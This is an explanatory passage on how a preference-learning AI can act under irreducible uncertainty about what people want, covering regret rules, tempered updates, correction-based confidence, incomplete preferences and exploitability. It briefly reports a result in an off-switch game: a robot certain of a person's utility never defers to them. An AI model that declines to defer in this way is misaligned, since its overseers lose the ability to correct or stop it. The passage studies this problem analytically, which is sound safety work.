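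Regret avoids this problem because it compares actions under the same reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use it to decide both what to do and when to stop asking:

1. Calculate a policy's regret under each reward that is still possible.
2. Take the largest of these losses. This is the policy's maximum regret.
3. Choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, called the *minimax regret*.
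4. Keep asking questions until the minimax regret is acceptably low.

If d is either 1.386 or −0.614, stocking cake has a maximum regret of 0.614 and stocking fruit has one of 1.386, so the learner stocks cake for now. Ordinary choices never eliminate either value of d, so the maximum regret is still 0.614 after a million of them. Stocking cake on a random 69% of days would reduce it to an average of 0.43 per serving at best. Both figures exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the question remains unresolved.

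A learner may also be unsure where the identified set lies. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) consider a central bank that must choose an interest-rate path when the data don't determine how the economy would respond. One of their rules calculates the worst-case regret for each plausible version of the set and averages the results over the posterior. If temptation could be anything from 0 to 2, this average for stocking cake is about 0.61 after 100 choices and stays there.

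Regan and Boutilier's learner asks whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least some number. The person can answer by comparing an outcome with a gamble. The learner concentrates on rewards that are uncertain and important to its current policy or to the policy that would beat it. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about 68% of the original uncertainty remaining, measured by the total width of the ranges for the rewards. A learner that always asked about the widest range removed much more of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after questions about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

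So a learner can decide what to do without learning every detail of what the person wants. At the counter, one trustworthy answer about whether cake is at least as good as fruit would be enough.

The answer has to be accurate, though. Regan and Boutilier assume it is and leave noisy answers to future work. If the tempted person says yes while looking at the cake, the learner rules out the true value of d. Its calculated regret then falls to zero, but the person still loses 0.614 per serving.

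Orders placed a week ahead are a better source if the person feels no temptation when ordering. If the learner used only these orders and started from a flat prior, its average regret from stocking fruit would be about 0.06 after ten orders and 0.0001 after 100. Jiang points out that combining data from different studies means intersecting their identified sets, and the two kinds of choice can be combined the same way. But if the learner also allows for a pull of up to 2 toward fruit on the order form, both kinds of choice fit any d from −0.614 to 1.386, so the intersection rules out nothing.

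The rule also takes a lot of computation. Regan and Boutilier could calculate minimax regret exactly only for small problems, although an approximation was off by well under 10% on average. The rule also protects the person only against hypotheses in the set. A learner that assumes no temptation has only one possible value of d, so its worst-case regret is zero and it stops asking.

### Weaker updates

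A learner that suspects its model is wrong could simply learn more slowly. The statistician Peter Grünwald has argued for *tempered* posteriors in such cases. These raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R)^η

With η = 0.1, 100 choices count as ten. After 100 choices, the learner that assumes no temptation then gives a 2% probability to the person preferring fruit, where ordinary updating would give 2 in 10 billion. But it reaches 2 in 10 billion after 1,000 choices. The odds between two rewards now grow roughly as

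e^(ηn[K(R₂) − K(R₁)])

where K is again the KL divergence. Multiplying every divergence by η does not change which is smallest, so the posterior still concentrates on d = 1.386.

Tempering is more useful when the learner's confidence swings wildly. In the earlier tie between d = 1 and d = −1, the odds after 10,000 choices typically favored one or the other by around e¹⁰⁰ to 1. With η = 0.01, they would be around e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

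A designer could also reduce η as data accumulate, say to 10/n after n choices. The record would then never count for more than ten choices, and the learner would always value a perfect answer at about 0.005 per serving. It might keep asking if questions were a small enough burden, but 0.005 is far below the 0.614 that the answer would save the person.

Weaker updates also discount good evidence. Ten advance orders gave the learner that models temptation an average of about 4.7 nats of evidence. With η = 0.1, it would need 100 orders for the same update. Ordinary choices at the counter still wouldn't move its odds of 3 to 1, because their likelihood ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1.

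### Confidence from corrections

Tempering treats all evidence alike. Andreea Bobu and colleagues have proposed a more selective method for robots that people correct by hand. When someone pushes a robot arm off its path, the robot checks how well any reward in its model explains the push. If one explains it well, the robot learns from the correction; otherwise, it infers that its model is probably missing something and learns much less. In the Boltzmann formula, the robot estimates b as well as the reward, and a low b means that the person's actions reveal little about the reward.

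This would help the caterer's robot from earlier, which knew about taste and price but not allergies. It does not help at the counter, where the wrong model fits every choice. Suppose the learner adds a surcharge to cake to see how consistently the person chooses. With no surcharge, the tempted fruit lover takes cake 80% of the time. A surcharge that lowers their reward by 1 reduces this to 60%, and one that lowers it by 2 reduces it to 35%. A person with d = 1.386, b = 1 and no temptation would behave the same way, so the learner infers that b is 1 and has full confidence in its model.

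The set-based approach has its own test of fit, with the same limit. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* proves that the posterior probability of an empty identified set tends to 1 if no hypothesis comes close to fitting, and to 0 if some hypothesis fits. Suppose the learner assumes that temptation is never above 0.5. The choices at the counter then imply that d is between 0.886 and 1.386. That set is not empty, so the test does not detect the error, although the true value is −0.614. The advance orders imply that d is between −1.114 and −0.614. No value of d is in both ranges, so with both kinds of choice the learner would discover that its model is wrong.

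When a learner can't explain a correction, its low confidence protects the person only if it leads the learner to ask. If the learner merely gives the correction less weight, it carries on much as before. The caterer's order for the guest with an allergy would then have little effect, even though it was the most important order of the day.

### Leaving options unranked

All of these designs assume that d has a true value, but a person may have no overall preference between cake and fruit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person as having several utility functions. If one option is better than another under some of these functions and worse under others, the person cannot rank the two options, and their preferences are *incomplete*.

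When such a person has to choose anyway, Benavoli and colleagues assume that they weigh the utilities differently each time. Suppose cake is better than fruit by 2 for pleasure and worse by 2 for how the person feels afterwards. If the weight on pleasure averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the person takes cake about 80% of the time, without feeling temptation or making mistakes. A learner that assumes a single utility would still infer that the person chooses noisily and values cake 1.386 more than fruit.

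Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced choices can make a fully rational person look error-prone in this way. In their version of the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of the person's utility but thinks the person makes mistakes never finds it best to defer. They see the same flaw in training data for language models, since annotators usually have to pick one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable.

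One remedy is to let people decline to rank options, and to have the learner learn several utilities and compare its own options on all of them. If the person is rational, deferring to them is *never dominated*, meaning no other option is strictly better. Suppose the counter has fruit and the learner is considering a switch to cake. Cake would give more pleasure but make the afternoon worse, so the learner has no grounds for switching without asking.

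This guarantee does not ensure that the robot defers. It need not choose an undominated option, and it is undecided when its options are incomparable. If the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain of the person's utilities, deferring is always dominated, as before. If the robot is uncertain of them, whether deferring is dominated depends on the case. Benavoli and colleagues also show that, in the version with a single utility, a robot with no uncertainty never defers if communication has any cost, even when the person is rational. They expect a robot to defer more often when there are several utilities, because these are harder to learn than one.

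Allowing for incomplete preferences does not separate preference from bias either, because someone still has to decide which pulls count as utilities. A designer could count the pull toward the cake as one of the person's utilities and their calmer preference for fruit as another. The learner would then leave the desserts unranked, much as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does. But if the pull is a bias, fruit is better, and the learner's neutrality leaves the person worse off.

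### Useless or exploitable?

A learner whose uncertainty never goes away might keep asking people questions forever or never act. It can partly avoid this by asking only when acting without an answer could lose more reward than asking would. Suppose a question reduces the person's reward by 5. If the learner is stocking the counter for five servings, choosing cake can reduce their reward by at most about 3, so it should stock cake without asking. For 10,000 servings, the worst-case loss is 6,140, so a good question is well worth asking.

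There is also evidence that a cautious learner can be selective about when it asks for help. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained a system on images of handwritten digits. It earned 1 for naming a digit correctly, 0 for a mistake, and 0.25 for an action that amounted to asking for help. The researchers trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict these rewards, and their most cautious policy was optimized for the least favorable of 20 networks drawn from it. When this policy handled one image at a time, it asked for help with 89% of pictures of clothing, which were absent from its training, but with only 2% of new digits. A policy that relied on a single network asked for help with about 2% of the clothing. When one cautious policy had to handle all the clothing images at once, the rate of asking fell to 29%.

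When shown letters, the system asked for help 68% of the time, and the letters it didn't ask about, such as o and s, looked like digits. Like the ensembles described earlier, it asks only when its members disagree, so it would not ask about cake if none of them accounted for temptation.

The charge of uselessness is harder to answer when no available question would help. The regret rule then still indicates a problem, even though watching another ordinary choice has no value. The learner can meanwhile choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, but it should stop repeating the same question and tell someone that the answer depends on an assumption it can't test.

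The standard argument that such a learner can be exploited is called a *money pump*. Suppose the learner can't rank cake and fruit, and is holding a slice of cake for the person. A trader offers fruit for it, and the learner accepts, since neither is better. The trader then offers a slightly smaller slice of cake for the fruit, and the learner accepts again, ending up with less cake than it started with. The learner can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. The drawbacks seem minor. The learner has to remember its past trades, and what it accepts depends on where it started. It would take the smaller slice if it had begun with fruit, but not if it had begun with the larger slice.

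Worst-case rules have a more serious weakness, because one extreme hypothesis can determine the decision. A bakery could persuade the designer to add the hypothesis that the person likes cake more by 50 but is so embarrassed about it that they take it only 80% of the time. This hypothesis fits the choices perfectly, with t = −48.6. The maximum regret of stocking fruit would then rise to 50, so the learner would stock cake, or at best serve fruit on about 1% of days. A limit on how much anyone could care about dessert would prevent this, but the designer would have to get that limit from somewhere other than the person's choices.
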